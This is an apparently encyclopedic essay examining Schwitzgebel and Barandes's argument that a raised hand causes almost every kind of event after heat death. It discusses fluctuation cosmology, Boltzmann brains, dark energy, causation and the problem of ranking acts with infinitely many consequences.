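# "Almost Everything You Do Causes Almost Everything": the argument that actions have infinitely many effects after heat death

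## The claim and the endless universe it assumes

Most cosmologists expect the universe to continue expanding and cooling long after the last star has burned out. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and Jacob Barandes, a philosopher of physics, argue that if the universe lasts forever and new galaxies keep forming by chance, then an ordinary action such as raising a hand today helps to cause almost every kind of event that can happen later, including wars, rescues, plagues, and good poems.

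Both uses of "almost" matter. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Repetition and Value in an Infinite Universe*, limits the effects to kinds of event that are physically possible, have a probability above zero, fit a finite description and are not unique. The event must also be smaller than a galaxy. A unique event involves one particular thing or place. On this view, raising a hand will help send some baseball unharmed through some brick wall in a galaxy that does not exist yet, but it will never send this particular baseball through that particular wall. Quantum physics makes such an event extremely improbable but not impossible. "Cause" here means only that the later event would not have happened when and where it did without the raised hand, and that an unbroken physical chain (a "ripple") connects the two.

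The idea first appeared on Schwitzgebel's blog, The Splintered Mind, on 18 March 2021. The post, *Almost Everything You Do Causes Almost Everything* (Schwitzgebel, 2021), followed a single photon off a raised hand and covered the cosmology in a few sentences. Readers objected to the cosmology. One argued that endless time does not by itself guarantee that every possible event occurs. Another thought that expansion would eventually leave each particle alone in its own region of space, with nothing to hit. Schwitzgebel conceded that the step from "infinite" to "everything" was too fast and that the post had left some assumptions implicit.

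The chapter with Barandes, in draft by June 2022, spells out those assumptions, and its title includes the qualifier "Under Certain Not Wholly Implausible Assumptions". The magazine Nautilus published the cosmological part in December 2023 as an excerpt, *Could the Universe Be Infinite?* (Schwitzgebel and Barandes, 2023), which Schwitzgebel also posted on the blog. Princeton University Press published the book, *The Weirdness of the World*, in January 2024.

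### Heat death and fluctuations

Stars run out of fuel. The remains of some become part of later stars, which also run out. Others become black holes, which slowly evaporate through Hawking radiation, a faint glow that quantum effects produce near a black hole's edge. Eventually only a cold, thin, nearly even spread of particles remains. Physicists call this heat death and describe it as a state of high entropy, close to equilibrium. Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements look the same from outside. Gas spreads out because there are vastly more ways for it to fill a room evenly than to gather in one corner.

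But this is only a tendency, because a drop in entropy is improbable but never quite impossible, as Ludwig Boltzmann showed when he worked out the statistics in the late nineteenth century. The chance of a drop of size ΔS is proportional to e^(−ΔS), so small drops are common and large ones extremely rare. Such a chance drop is called a fluctuation. Schwitzgebel and Barandes suppose that after heat death, seven particles will now and then converge on the same small region, more rarely 700, and very rarely 7 trillion. Boltzmann also proposed that our part of the cosmos might be the aftermath of one enormous fluctuation in a universe otherwise long past heat death. Carroll (2017) recounts this history at length in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*.

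### The premises

The case begins with the claim that space is infinite. Telescopes reach about 47 billion light-years in every direction, and it would be a strange coincidence if everything stopped just there, with us at the exact centre. A finite universe would need either an edge or a closed shape. An edge would require new laws about what happens to particles that reach it, and nobody has evidence for one. In a closed universe, a traveller who kept going would return to the start, as Pac-Man leaves one side of the screen and re-enters on the other. Nobody has evidence for that either, and Schwitzgebel adds that the visible part of space shows no measurable curvature. This last point is weaker than it looks, because flatness counts against the simplest closed shape, the three-dimensional version of a sphere's surface, but not against a shape like Pac-Man's screen, which is both flat and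 closed. The argument also relies on the cosmologists Alex Vilenkin, Max Tegmark and Andrei Linde, who hold that infinite space follows naturally from the best theories of inflation, the burst of very rapid expansion that probably began our universe.

Endless space would contain infinitely many galaxies with stars, planets and laws of nature like ours, which "Almost Everything You Do Causes Almost Everything" calls sibling galaxies. Even if only one region in 10⁵⁰⁰ resembled our own, an infinite number would. Nearly all of these galaxies are too far away for any signal from Earth to reach. Raising a hand can have infinitely many effects only if the galaxies lie in its future, so the argument depends far more on time than on space.

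Schwitzgebel reasons similarly about time. He finds no evidence of a last moment, no theory that requires one, and nothing to suggest that time stops at heat death. Particles, waves or fields continue to exist after it.

The next premise is that fluctuations have no upper limit on size. Carroll also expects a universe that fluctuates forever to produce whole solar systems and galaxies. Carroll estimates that assembling a working brain from the faint radiation of the far future would take an entropy drop of about 10⁶⁶. That would happen at a rate of roughly e^(−10⁶⁶), which is so small that it makes no difference whether the rate is per second or per billion years. For the ordinary matter of the Milky Way, about 10⁶⁸ protons and neutrons, the same formula gives a drop of about 10¹¹⁰. This is still below the region's total entropy of about 10¹²², so a galaxy is possible. Because that total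 is finite, "no limit" is too strong for this setting, but the argument needs nothing bigger than a galaxy.

Given infinite time, even events with such low odds can still be expected to happen. The authors illustrate this with a coin flipped once a second. Any given flip has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of starting a run of 100 heads, so a run starts about once every 4 × 10²² years, or three trillion times the present age of the universe. As the flips continue, the chance of never having seen such a run approaches zero, and in endless flipping the run occurs infinitely many times. The same is true of any event that is finitely probable, which means that its probability is one over some finite number, however large. This definition excludes events of zero probability and, if there are any, of infinitesimal probability. Two galaxies matching to infinite precision might be an example, so the authors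 require only a match within a margin, such as a trillionth of the radius of a proton.

Unlike the coin's odds, the chance of a new galaxy might fall over time. Suppose it were one in 10¹⁰⁰ during the first era after heat death and halved in each later era. Added up over all of time, the chances would come to two in 10¹⁰⁰, and almost certainly no galaxy would ever form. So Schwitzgebel and Barandes assume "for good measure" that the rate of galaxy-sized fluctuations does not keep falling. This is slightly more than they need, since a rate that shrank as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on would still add up to infinity. Their reason is that each fluctuation fades back into the same heat-death state as before, with the same small chance of another.

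That reasoning suits a box of gas better than an expanding universe. Carroll points out that if expansion merely continues, matter thins out towards nothing and leaves no material for a brain, let alone a galaxy. But if dark energy, the unknown cause of the expansion's acceleration, is a constant energy of empty space, the universe approaches a condition called de Sitter space. Every observer there is surrounded by a horizon, beyond which space recedes too fast for light to cross. Like the edge of a black hole, this horizon gives off a faint thermal glow, at around 10⁻³³ electronvolts. The temperature never drops below that, which makes de Sitter space something like Boltzmann's box.

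### A far future in which nothing happens

Physicists disagree about whether that glow can produce anything. It may be like a box of gas at a steady temperature, which looks still from outside but is full of moving molecules that, very rarely, all end up in one corner. Or it may be like an electron in the lowest energy level of an atom. Repeated measurements of the electron's position give scattered results, which is why physicists speak of quantum fluctuations, but while the electron is undisturbed its quantum state is stationary, meaning that nothing about it changes over time.

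Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2014), in *De Sitter Space Without Dynamical Quantum Fluctuations*, argue that the far future resembles the electron. Expansion carries every leftover disturbance out across the horizon enormously faster than large fluctuations could arise. The region then settles into its vacuum state, which is both thermal and stationary. The mathematics assigns a brain a probability above zero in this state. But as Boddy, Carroll and Pollack (2015) explain in *Why Boltzmann Brains Don't Fluctuate Into Existence From the De Sitter Vacuum*, this is the probability that a measuring device would find a brain if such a device existed. A device is itself a system far from equilibrium, and the vacuum contains no such systems, so no brain or galaxy forms.

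This argument makes two assumptions. The first is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the quantum state is the whole of reality and events occur only when that state branches, although Carroll thinks similar reasoning works for Bohmian mechanics, a rival interpretation. The second is that the space of possible quantum states has infinitely many dimensions. If the number were finite, the state would eventually return arbitrarily close to an earlier one, and fluctuations would occur again. The physicists Lisa Dyson, Matthew Kleban and Leonard Susskind have given reasons to expect such a return, based on the finite entropy of the horizon. The physicist Seth Lloyd objects that, on a broader account of what it is for something to "happen", plenty happens even in a stationary state. Carroll grants that the question is "murky in the current state of the art".

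Schwitzgebel and Barandes know of the objection and deal with it by assuming that the random behaviour of quantum systems persists after heat death without observers. They acknowledge that this excludes a universe stuck in a stationary ground state. They add that the assumption is consistent with most approaches to quantum theory, including most many-worlds and Bohmian versions. It is, but that gives it little support, because the objection arises within those same approaches. They also trace their picture from Boltzmann through "at least some time slices of Sean Carroll", a phrase that alludes to Carroll's change of view. Loew, in *Boltzmannian Immortality*, quotes Carroll as holding in 2010 that after heat death "every allowed thing will happen", but four years later Carroll co-authored the case against that view.

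The argument has a fallback that doesn't need fluctuations out of heat death. Black holes might seed new big bangs, fresh inflation might start somewhere, or the universe might collapse and begin again. Each of these would supply new galaxies, but our actions would affect those galaxies only if the new beginnings were sensitive to small differences in what came earlier, a condition the 2021 post states. Schwitzgebel describes an "Erasure Cosmology" in which this condition fails, and a new big bang unfolds in exactly the same way whether or not anybody raised a hand before it.

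### Boltzmann brains

If the far future does fluctuate, it raises a notorious problem. Small fluctuations are exponentially likelier than large ones, so for every galaxy that forms by chance, an enormous number of lone brains, complete with false memories, will form and soon dissolve. Cosmologists call them Boltzmann brains. In a universe that lasts long enough, they outnumber ordinary observers, the kind who evolve on planets, by far more than any other uncertainty in the calculation could offset. Carroll puts the number of ordinary observers in our observable universe between 10¹¹ and 10¹²⁴. About e^(10¹²²) Boltzmann brains would form in the time such a region takes to return to an earlier state.

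Carroll argues that looking around can't show that we are not floating brains, because nearly all observers with exactly our memories, including the memory of having just checked the night sky, would still be products of chance. His main objection is that anyone who accepts such a cosmology must conclude that their knowledge of physics probably fluctuated into their head, which removes their grounds for accepting the cosmology. He calls such a theory "cognitively unstable", meaning that it might be true but nobody could be justified in believing it. He recommends giving such theories a starting probability of zero, or very nearly. This objection applies directly to Schwitzgebel and Barandes's argument, because the process that makes their galaxies also makes the brains.

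Schwitzgebel replies that the problem goes away if some mechanism, such as new cosmic inflations, produces galaxies with intelligent life faster than Boltzmann brains form. Cosmologists have worked seriously on that proposal, but it runs into the measure problem, the lack of an agreed way to compare numbers of observers when all the numbers are infinite. It also makes the argument depend on new inflations instead of fluctuations, which raises the worry that the effects of our actions would be erased. Schwitzgebel's other reply, made elsewhere in the book, concerns evidence rather than physics.

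Schwitzgebel accepts that a high credence in being a Boltzmann brain is probably unstable, but he sees nothing unstable in a small one. Similarly, a person in a windowless room who learns about the world only from video screens might see footage suggesting that the screens are unreliable. That would cast doubt on the footage too, but the sensible response would be to trust the screens less, not to dismiss the footage. This argument weakens the case for Carroll's advice to set the probability at zero, though it does not show that a universe full of such brains is likely.

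Recent work has not settled the question. Page (2017), in *Bayes Keeps Boltzmann Brains at Bay*, agrees with Carroll that these theories should be rejected, but argues that ordinary reasoning about probabilities is enough to do so. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) argues against rejecting them for their number of Boltzmann brains, because given suitable prior probabilities, even observers who know their universe is full of such brains will reason as ordinary observers do. *Gauge symmetry and the arrow of time* (2025) disputes how the brains are counted, arguing that gravity makes them more likely near stars and planets than simple counts of possible states imply.

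*Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani, 2026) presents a model that raises a different problem. If the energy levels of a finite quantum universe are all whole-number multiples of one unit, its state returns exactly to its starting point after a fixed period, and the cycle repeats forever. If the starting state is chosen carefully, most observers in each cycle are ordinary. Such a universe is endless and contains infinitely many galaxies, but a kind of event missing from one cycle is missing from all of them. Endless time therefore supports the claim about "almost everything" only if the universe keeps producing new random outcomes.

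### Dark energy

The rate of fluctuation stays constant only if dark energy does, and recent measurements have put that in doubt. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) mapped nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars, and in March 2025 its results, combined with other measurements, strengthened the case that dark energy is weakening. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) stresses that the signal came from the combined data, and that a 2026 result has moved part of the evidence back towards a constant. Then in September a catalogue of almost 3,000 exploding stars again suggested that dark energy may be changing, as Lea (2026) reported in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving*. A 20-year galaxy survey published its final results in November, and according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the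 Cosmos?* (2026) they do not quite fit the leading theory either. A team at Yonsei University went further in 2025, claiming that the expansion is not accelerating at all, but Mapping Ignorance's *The universe is still accelerating* (2026) rejects this.

Weakening dark energy could hurt the argument in two ways. First, the universe could collapse. Space Daily's *After two decades in which standard cosmology favoured endless expansion* (2026) describes a model from a Cornell-led team in which expansion halts in 11 billion years and the universe ends in a Big Crunch about 20 billion years from now, far too soon for even one brain to fluctuate into existence. Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026) calls a crunch a "remote possibility" and endless expansion still the conventional wisdom. Second, dark energy could fade towards zero while expansion continues. The temperature of the horizon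 would then fall too, and by Carroll's formula, halving the temperature doubles the exponent that makes fluctuations rare. The expected number of new galaxies could be finite, or effectively zero, even though time would be endless.

Schwitzgebel and Barandes call infinite space "a reasonable default view", admit that they cannot prove the rest, and describe the whole picture as "a decent guess and at least a possibility worth taking seriously". Their claim that it is the most straightforward consequence of standard physical theory is bolder, because standard theory still leaves open whether a stationary vacuum fluctuates and whether dark energy lasts. For ethics, Schwitzgebel needs much less confidence in the picture, since on his account even a 0.01 per cent credence is enough to upset any attempt to add up all the consequences of an act.

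## How a raised hand is supposed to affect almost every kind of later event

The argument needs something to connect the endless supply of future galaxies to what people do now. In *The Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel and Barandes look for that connection by following one particle at a time. When somebody raises a hand, a photon that the desktop would have absorbed bounces off the hand instead, goes out of the window and leaves the atmosphere. Eventually it meets a hydrogen atom, a grain of dust, a star or some other "system". If it passes through without changing anything, they ignore that system and keep following the photon. Otherwise the system behaves slightly differently, and some other particle leaves it on a path that it would not have taken. This successor disturbs another system, which produces another successor, and the whole series is a ripple.

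A hand in full sunlight reflects roughly 10¹⁹ photons every second. Even a photon that falls into a black hole affects later events, because it adds a little to the black hole's mass, which makes the black hole bend passing light a little more. In the Hear This Idea interview *Eric Schwitzgebel on the Weirdness of the World*, Schwitzgebel points out that a tiny change of direction can put a photon in a very different place after 200 light-years.

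Long after heat death, one successor particle reaches a radio telescope on an Earth-like planet, in a galaxy that has formed by chance. The particle raises the telescope's reading just enough to trigger an alert. A scientist checks the alert instead of finishing an email. Because the email never goes out, her colleagues postpone a hiking trip on which she would have fallen to her death. Each step is extremely improbable, but Schwitzgebel and Barandes see no reason to think that the whole sequence has a probability of zero, and there is unlimited time for it to happen. By the same reasoning, raising the hand also causes another scientist's death.

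The conclusion excludes some events because of how the argument works. Endless waiting guarantees only finitely probable events, and a galaxy is the largest thing the paper assumes will keep forming, though it leaves "room for negotiation" on size. Unique events are excluded because the ripple reaches only look-alikes. It may change what some future double of Confucius says, but that double is not Confucius.

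### How a ripple could end

A raised hand's effects could stop spreading if time stopped, or if the universe settled into the stationary state that Boddy and colleagues expect, with nothing left to disturb. They could also stop if particles decayed into something that couldn't transmit them, or if a system absorbed a particle and passed on no effect. By a freak coincidence, a particle might disturb a system exactly as some other particle would have if the hand had stayed down, and that system would then behave as if the hand had never been raised.

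Schwitzgebel and Barandes deal with the occasional dead end by following several successors of each disturbed system. With n successors at each step, there are nᵐ after m steps, minus the few that stop. *Almost Everything You Do Causes Almost Everything* uses two, which gives about 10³⁰ after 100 steps. If each of the two has a 1 per cent chance of vanishing without effect, all the successors of one disturbed system die out in only about 1 in 10,000 cases, and a raised hand disturbs an enormous number of systems.

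A note in *The Weirdness of the World* gives a toy model of this. The chance that all the ripples stop is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ at the first moment, 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ at the second, 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ at the third, and so on. These chances add up to barely more than 10⁻¹⁰⁰ over all of time, so at least one ripple almost certainly continues forever. The chances would follow this pattern if the ripples multiplied tenfold at each moment and stopped independently of one another. If one group of ripples has a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of stopping altogether, the chance that ten such groups all stop is (10⁻¹⁰⁰)¹⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

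But independence is a large assumption, because the expansion of space acts on every ripple at once. If it cuts off one, it will tend to cut off the rest, however many successors are followed. Also, nᵐ grows without limit only if m does, which requires the particles to keep meeting things forever.

### Thinning matter and stretching light

Schwitzgebel and Barandes consider the possibility that systems become sparse so quickly that a particle meets only finitely many of them. They call this "one infinitude unsuccessfully chasing a faster infinitude" and see no reason to expect it after heat death. But standard cosmology predicts it for the matter that exists now.

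If space expands at a steady rate H, every distance grows as e^(Ht), so the density of matter falls as e^(−3Ht). A photon travelling at speed c through particles that each present a target area σ, with a density of n₀ today, can expect this many encounters over the whole of future time:

n₀σc ∫₀^∞ e^(−3Ht) dt = n₀σc / 3H

The photon's expected number of encounters is finite even though its path is infinite. *The Cosmological Constant Problem, an Inspiration for New Physics* gives a formula for the average density of the universe that works out at about 5.5 protons per cubic metre. Ordinary matter makes up about a twentieth of this, so there is roughly a quarter of an electron per cubic metre. The target area of a free electron is 6.65 × 10⁻²⁹ square metres. *Future and Origin of our Universe* gives a formula for H, the rate that expansion will settle to, which is about 84 per cent of today's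 rate, or 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ per second. These values give about 0.0009 encounters per photon, or roughly one for every thousand photons.

Craig, in *Observation of the Final Boundary Condition*, reached a similar figure for a universe without dark energy. Craig also estimated that a photon leaving our galaxy would have at most about a 1 per cent chance of ever hitting another galaxy, even if every galaxy were completely opaque.

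Even with a one-in-a-thousand chance each, 10¹⁹ photons would initially have about 10¹⁶ encounters in total. But a successor that sets out after a long delay crosses much emptier space. After about a trillion years, even 10⁸⁰ photons travelling between the galaxies would on average have less than one further encounter in total. Ripples can last longer inside a galaxy, where gravity holds the matter together, but only until the galaxy disperses.

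New fluctuations could solve this part of the problem. If galaxies keep forming at a steady rate in every region of a given size, their average density stays constant, and however low it is, a photon that flies forever will cross infinitely many of them. But the photon's wavelength grows as space expands, and its energy falls in proportion. Busha, Adams and colleagues (2003), in *Future Evolution of Cosmic Structure in an Accelerating Universe*, calculate that the background radiation left over from the Big Bang will have wavelengths longer than the distance to the horizon after 1,120 billion years, after which it acts as a slowly varying field rather than as particles. By the same arithmetic, green light reflected off a hand today reaches that point after about 1,250 billion years. Photons with more energy take longer, but according to *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, even the most energetic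 gamma rays end up with wavelengths larger than the horizon, once space has stretched them by a factor of 10⁵³.

*Almost Everything You Do Causes Almost Everything* listed energy loss as one way the ripple of effects could end, although the 2022 draft of the chapter does not. In 2021, Schwitzgebel's answer was to choose, at each step, the most energetic photon that the disturbed system emits differently within some period, such as a million years. This works as long as there are systems to meet, because a star struck by a weak photon goes on to emit energetic ones, which restore the ripple to full strength. But by Carroll's formula, the wait for a new galaxy is something like e^(10¹¹⁰) years, and after only about 10¹² years the photon is no stronger than the glow of the horizon. The typical wavelength of that glow is about the distance to the horizon, according to *Forecast for the Next Eon*.

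The chapter improves on the post by including electrons and other particles. An electron slows down as space expands, but it keeps its mass, so it could in principle remain until a galaxy formed around it, though something would probably disturb it first. The formula that gives an exponent of 10¹¹⁰ for a galaxy gives only about 10³⁹ for an electron and its antiparticle, a positron. Long before any galaxy appeared, a positron that formed by chance should annihilate the original electron and leave the new one in its place. Whether the raised hand still has an effect after that depends on whether the new electron is somewhere it would not otherwise have been.

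The raised hand's influence may have its best chance of lasting if the region inside our horizon is a sealed system with a finite number of quantum states, the idea behind the recurrences that Dyson, Kleban and Susskind expect. Quantum evolution never turns two different states into the same one, so a region in which the hand went up would remain different forever from one in which it stayed down, and every later fluctuation would start from that difference. Boddy and colleagues take the opposing view that expansion sweeps disturbances out across the horizon for good. This would be a problem for the hand's lasting influence even if fluctuations continued afterwards, which they deny.

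### Into a new Big Bang

If future galaxies come from new big bangs instead, the effects of a raised hand have to reach them. Garriga, Mukhanov and colleagues studied a version of this problem in *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations*, where they asked whether a dying civilisation could send a message to a later one. If dark energy is constant, bubbles of new inflation should form at a steady rate, and each should go on to produce infinitely many galaxies. A strong enough container left drifting in space might end up inside one of these bubbles. But black holes also form by chance, about e^(10¹²²) times as often, so one would almost certainly swallow the container first.

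Garriga and colleagues also consider a collapsing object that sets off inflation inside the black hole it forms. For one common theory of inflation, they put the odds at about e^(−10¹⁴). The odds improve if the new inflation happens at higher energy, but then the container has to be smaller, and at the highest energies it could hold less than one bit of information. The most promising case for a ripple is a speculative theory in which every black hole opens into a new universe, so that anything falling in might pass through. Influence on a new Big Bang is therefore not ruled out, but the fallback needs one of these routes to work, in addition to new galaxies.

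### When endless time is enough

The difference between a coin with fixed odds and a chance that halves in every era follows from the Borel–Cantelli lemma. If the chances of an event over all the trials add up to a finite total, the event almost certainly happens only a finite number of times, and perhaps never. If the total is infinite and the trials are independent, the event almost certainly happens infinitely often.

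If each trial has a constant 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of success, the probability of no success after N trials is about e^(−N/10¹⁰⁰), which is roughly 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ after 10¹⁰² trials. If the chance instead starts at 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and halves with each trial, the probability of ever succeeding is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Nearly all of that comes from the first few trials, so further trials barely increase it.

The argument therefore needs more than the assumption that galaxies keep forming at a steady rate. The scientist is saved only if a galaxy forms, a particle from the ripple reaches it, and the particle can still change something. If a photon's chance of triggering the telescope is proportional to its energy, that chance shrinks by a factor of e about every 17 billion years, so the chances add up to a finite total however many galaxies the photon crosses. With photons alone, the argument stays in the halving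 case. To get back to the coin case, it needs a carrier whose ability to change things does not fade.

Some readers of *Almost Everything You Do Causes Almost Everything* raised other doubts about probability. One noted that there are infinitely many numbers between 1 and 2 and none of them is 7. Another wrote that if the range of possible states has no bounds, whole regions of it may never occur. Schwitzgebel replied that the argument concerns galaxy-sized collections of particles, matched within a margin of error. He also mentioned Poincaré recurrence, the theorem that certain closed systems keep returning to nearly the same state. The theorem is a good answer for particles in a box, but it does not apply to particles that spread out through ever-expanding space.

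The chance of success on each of many separate trials can stay constant forever, as a fair coin's one-in-two chance of heads can. A third reader mistakenly argued that a tiny probability must shrink towards zero over infinite time. That is true of the chances that a one-time event happens at each moment, because they must add up to at most one.

### Is this causation?

Other readers questioned the word "causes". Many systems, including most living things, return to a stable state after a small disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. One reader concluded that a photon that hits such a system might as well never have arrived. Schwitzgebel replied to a similar comment that a system that absorbs a photon gains energy and must act differently in some way. This is true even of the marble, since friction turns the push into a trace of heat that the bowl gives off. But the difference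 may never grow beyond that heat, so the argument depends on rare systems that happen to be close to a threshold, like the telescope. The reply also doesn't cover light that loses energy as space expands, because that energy doesn't warm anything else.

Another reader compared the ripple to a signal mixed with so many others that it becomes noise, and doubted that noise can count as a cause. Schwitzgebel answered that even if the information is lost, it can still be true that the scientist would not have died but for the photon off the hand. He regards whether this is enough to call the hand a cause as a separate question about terminology. He prefers a liberal use of the word but does not much mind a stricter one.

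This liberal use of "cause" has a precedent in the philosopher David Lewis, who proposed in 1973 that one event causes another if a chain of events connects them, each of which would not have happened without the one before. Schwitzgebel's standard is stricter in one way, because he also requires the last event to depend on the first. His account therefore avoids a familiar objection to Lewis. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking. Lewis's account implies that the boulder caused the hiker's survival, which seems wrong. On Schwitzgebel's account it did not, since the hiker would have survived without the boulder.

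Lewis also discussed a case much like the raised hand, in which someone writes a reference that wins a candidate a job. The rejected rival takes a job elsewhere and meets a future spouse there, and their descendants live and die. Lewis accepted that the letter was among the causes of those deaths, but called such causation "sensitive", because almost any change in the circumstances would have broken the link. James Woodward later argued that people are reluctant to call something a cause when the link is this fragile. The link between the raised hand and the scientist's rescue is about as fragile as a link can be, which would explain why the claim sounds false to many people even if Schwitzgebel's counterfactual is true.

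Schwitzgebel's claim that the scientist would have died if the hand had stayed down is harder to defend than he suggests, because it assumes that she would still have existed. Her galaxy formed by chance. If the ripple had already disturbed the particles that became her galaxy, then without the hand there would probably have been no scientist to save. The example works only if the ripple misses all of that material and hits the telescope. Even then, if quantum events are truly random, the same galaxy might not have formed in a history without the hand. But most people hold chance events fixed when the imagined change doesn't affect them. Someone who declines to bet on heads and then sees the coin land heads will say "I would have won". If that reasoning is legitimate, Schwitzgebel can hold the galaxy fixed too, provided that the ripple had no part in making it.

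### Signals and puppets

Schwitzgebel and Barandes also argue that people can send signals to their near-duplicates in the far future. The ripple from a raised right hand will affect some people who are like the person who raised it, and some of those will think "right hand" because the ripple arrived. For example, it might change the weather, which changes the grape harvest, which changes somebody's diet and eventually which neurons fire. Most of these people will have no idea that anyone has signalled to them, so Schwitzgebel and Barandes pick out the ones who believe they are receiving a signal if, and only if, they are. They compare this with Neil Sinhababu's procedure for writing love letters between possible worlds, and note that theirs has the advantage of a real causal connection.

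It is an odd kind of signal, because the same raised hand will make other duplicates think "left hand", and nothing tells a recipient which group they belong to. The information that a message would normally carry comes entirely from choosing the right recipients afterwards. *Many worlds in one* makes a related point about sending containers into new inflating regions. If the laws of physics allow somebody to receive a given message, infinitely many people will receive it anyway, and sending it does not improve the chances.

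*The Weirdness of the World* uses "puppet" for someone who does a certain thing because an earlier person acted in order to make a future person do it. Anyone who accepts the argument can therefore wave a hand intending that somebody will write a particular essay, and if the argument is right, somebody will. The wave's effects might, for example, include an internet outage that keeps a discouraged philosopher from doing anything but writing it. The book recommends intending good things. Equally many bad things will follow, but only as unintended side effects.

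Controlling a series of actions is harder. The ripples from raising your right hand might go to different regions of the future universe than the ripples from raising your left hand a moment later, so there may be no puppet who copies both movements in order. The control is also not robust, because raising your right hand in a slightly different way might send its ripples elsewhere.

Schwitzgebel and Barandes solve this by supposing that space is closed, like Pac-Man's screen. If every ripple also crosses every other infinitely often, some duplicates will feel the effects of both hands, and a few of them will raise their own right and left hands in response. Under constant dark energy, though, a closed shape would not be enough on its own. As *Future and Origin of our Universe* explains, space then expands forever whichever way it curves, and there is a limit to how much of it our actions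 can ever reach. No ripple could travel all the way round unless closed space were small enough to fit within that limit. The constant dark energy that keeps fluctuations going in the first part of the argument is therefore an obstacle to the puppeteer.

The last step applies the argument to the past. If the future is infinite and the Big Bang was the beginning of everything, we live within the first 14 billion years of an endless history. Schwitzgebel and Barandes compare this to drawing ball number 14 billion from a lottery with infinitely many balls. They find it more natural to suppose that something came before the Big Bang, and something before that, without end. Somewhere in that past, a person much like the reader may have frowned, intending to make later people frown, and the reader may now be frowning as a result. Schwitzgebel and Barandes say they can "work ourselves into the mood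 of finding this probable".

The lottery is a weak reason to believe that the past is infinite. Any finite number would look suspiciously low in an infinite lottery, so the same reasoning would count against a beginning whether 14 billion or 14 trillion years had passed. Even an infinite past would not be enough to make anyone a puppet today. A ripple from an earlier world would also have to come through our Big Bang and still make a difference afterward.

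## Can actions be ranked if each has infinitely many good and bad effects?

Suppose that every action's effects continue forever. Schwitzgebel considers a choice between giving a large sum to a good charity and burning the money to set fire to the house of a neighbour with an annoying dog. The gift has short-term value m and the fire has short-term value n, where m is much larger than n. If each act also has infinitely many good and bad effects, the gift is worth m + ∞ − ∞ in total and the fire n + ∞ − ∞. Neither expression has a value, because ∞ − ∞ can come out as anything, depending on how the good and bad effects are combined. A theory that ranks acts by their total consequences therefore cannot rank the gift above the fire.

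Bostrom's *Infinite Ethics* (2011) describes an older version of this worry. If the universe already contains infinite happiness and infinite suffering, and a person can change only a finite amount of either, then nothing anyone does alters the totals. This version is fairly simple to fix. Wilkinson's *Infinite aggregation* (2020) describes a choice between rescuing one person and rescuing five others in an infinite universe. Both totals are infinite, but the outcomes differ only for those six people, so one can subtract person by person. Five gains and one loss leave a difference of four in favour of saving the five. Schwitzgebel's version is harder to fix because the differences between the two outcomes continue forever.

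Schwitzgebel later used the undefined sum as the infinite version of what he calls the washout argument against longtermism, the view that effects on the very distant future should influence present choices. The undefined sum is also a problem for people who care about more than consequences, if they would count an infinitely good result as a reason to act.

### Why a small credence is enough

Someone might be 99.99 per cent sure that Infinitary Cosmology, Schwitzgebel's name for the whole picture of endless galaxies and endless ripples, is false. If an act is worth k in that case, its expected value is

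0.9999 × k + 0.0001 × (∞ − ∞)

and this is undefined too. If the good effects outweigh the bad, the second part becomes 0.0001 × ∞, which is simply ∞, and every act gets the same infinite score. Lowering the credence further makes no difference, since any positive fraction of infinity is still infinite. Only a credence of exactly zero would help, and none of the doubts about the physics justifies that.

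Michelle Hutchinson, responding to a talk by Wilkinson, suggested acting as if the universe were finite, because if it is infinite and no outcomes can be compared, expected value can't guide our choices anyway. This is a sensible policy, but ordinary expected-value theory has no rule for ignoring a possibility because it makes outcomes impossible to compare. Schwitzgebel similarly would stop judging acts by their total expected value over the lifetime of the cosmos, and would discount distant effects or limit which ones count. He accepts that no such limit will be entirely elegant.

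### The escapes Schwitzgebel rejects

An optimist might say that good outweighs bad over large enough stretches of space and time. If k now stands for the value of an act's effects between the short term and heat death, the gift is worth m + k + ∞ and the fire is worth n + k + ∞. These values are defined, but they are equal because adding a finite number to infinity leaves it unchanged. If a pessimist says that bad outweighs good instead, both values are minus infinity, so the acts are still tied.

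Whether the two acts tie depends on the kind of infinity used. *Evaluating the Infinite* uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite quantities but follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic, so adding one to an infinite number makes it larger. The gift would therefore rank higher if the same infinite remainder followed both acts. But different people live and die after each act, so the remainders differ, possibly by far more than m and n do.

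Schwitzgebel argues that we can't assume good and bad effects balance exactly, with both remainders equal to zero. Even if every region of the future has an expected value of zero, the law of large numbers brings only the average close to zero, while the sum can drift further and further away. Comparing averages or ratios of good to bad instead of sums produces another tie, because a finite advantage spread over ever more effects shrinks to zero.

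Dominance reasoning ranks an act above the alternative if the act does better whatever else happens. It correctly ranks a lottery with an infinite expected prize below the same lottery with an extra $1,000. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran has extended this reasoning to more cases, but Schwitzgebel answers that the gift and the fire are not among them, because each starts its own series of later effects, and some of those series would make the fire turn out better.

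He also argues that the two acts are symmetrical. The gift will eventually cause something as bad as burning down the house, and the fire something as good as the gift, so both can be written as m + n + ∞ − ∞. This argument is too quick because it moves one effect from the distant future to the front of the series, which is the kind of regrouping that Schwitzgebel forbids when other people use it to rank the acts.

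A commenter on Schwitzgebel's blog post *How Not to Calculate Utilities in an Infinite Universe* (2023) proposed another solution. More causes contribute to an event the further away it is in time, so our share in it might shrink as the inverse square of time. Our shares would then add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, or about 1.64. Schwitzgebel replied that when two people each keep flipping a coin, the ratio of their heads approaches one to one, but the difference between their totals does not settle on a value. He is right about the coins, but every flip in his example counts equally, while later events count for less in the commenter's proposal.

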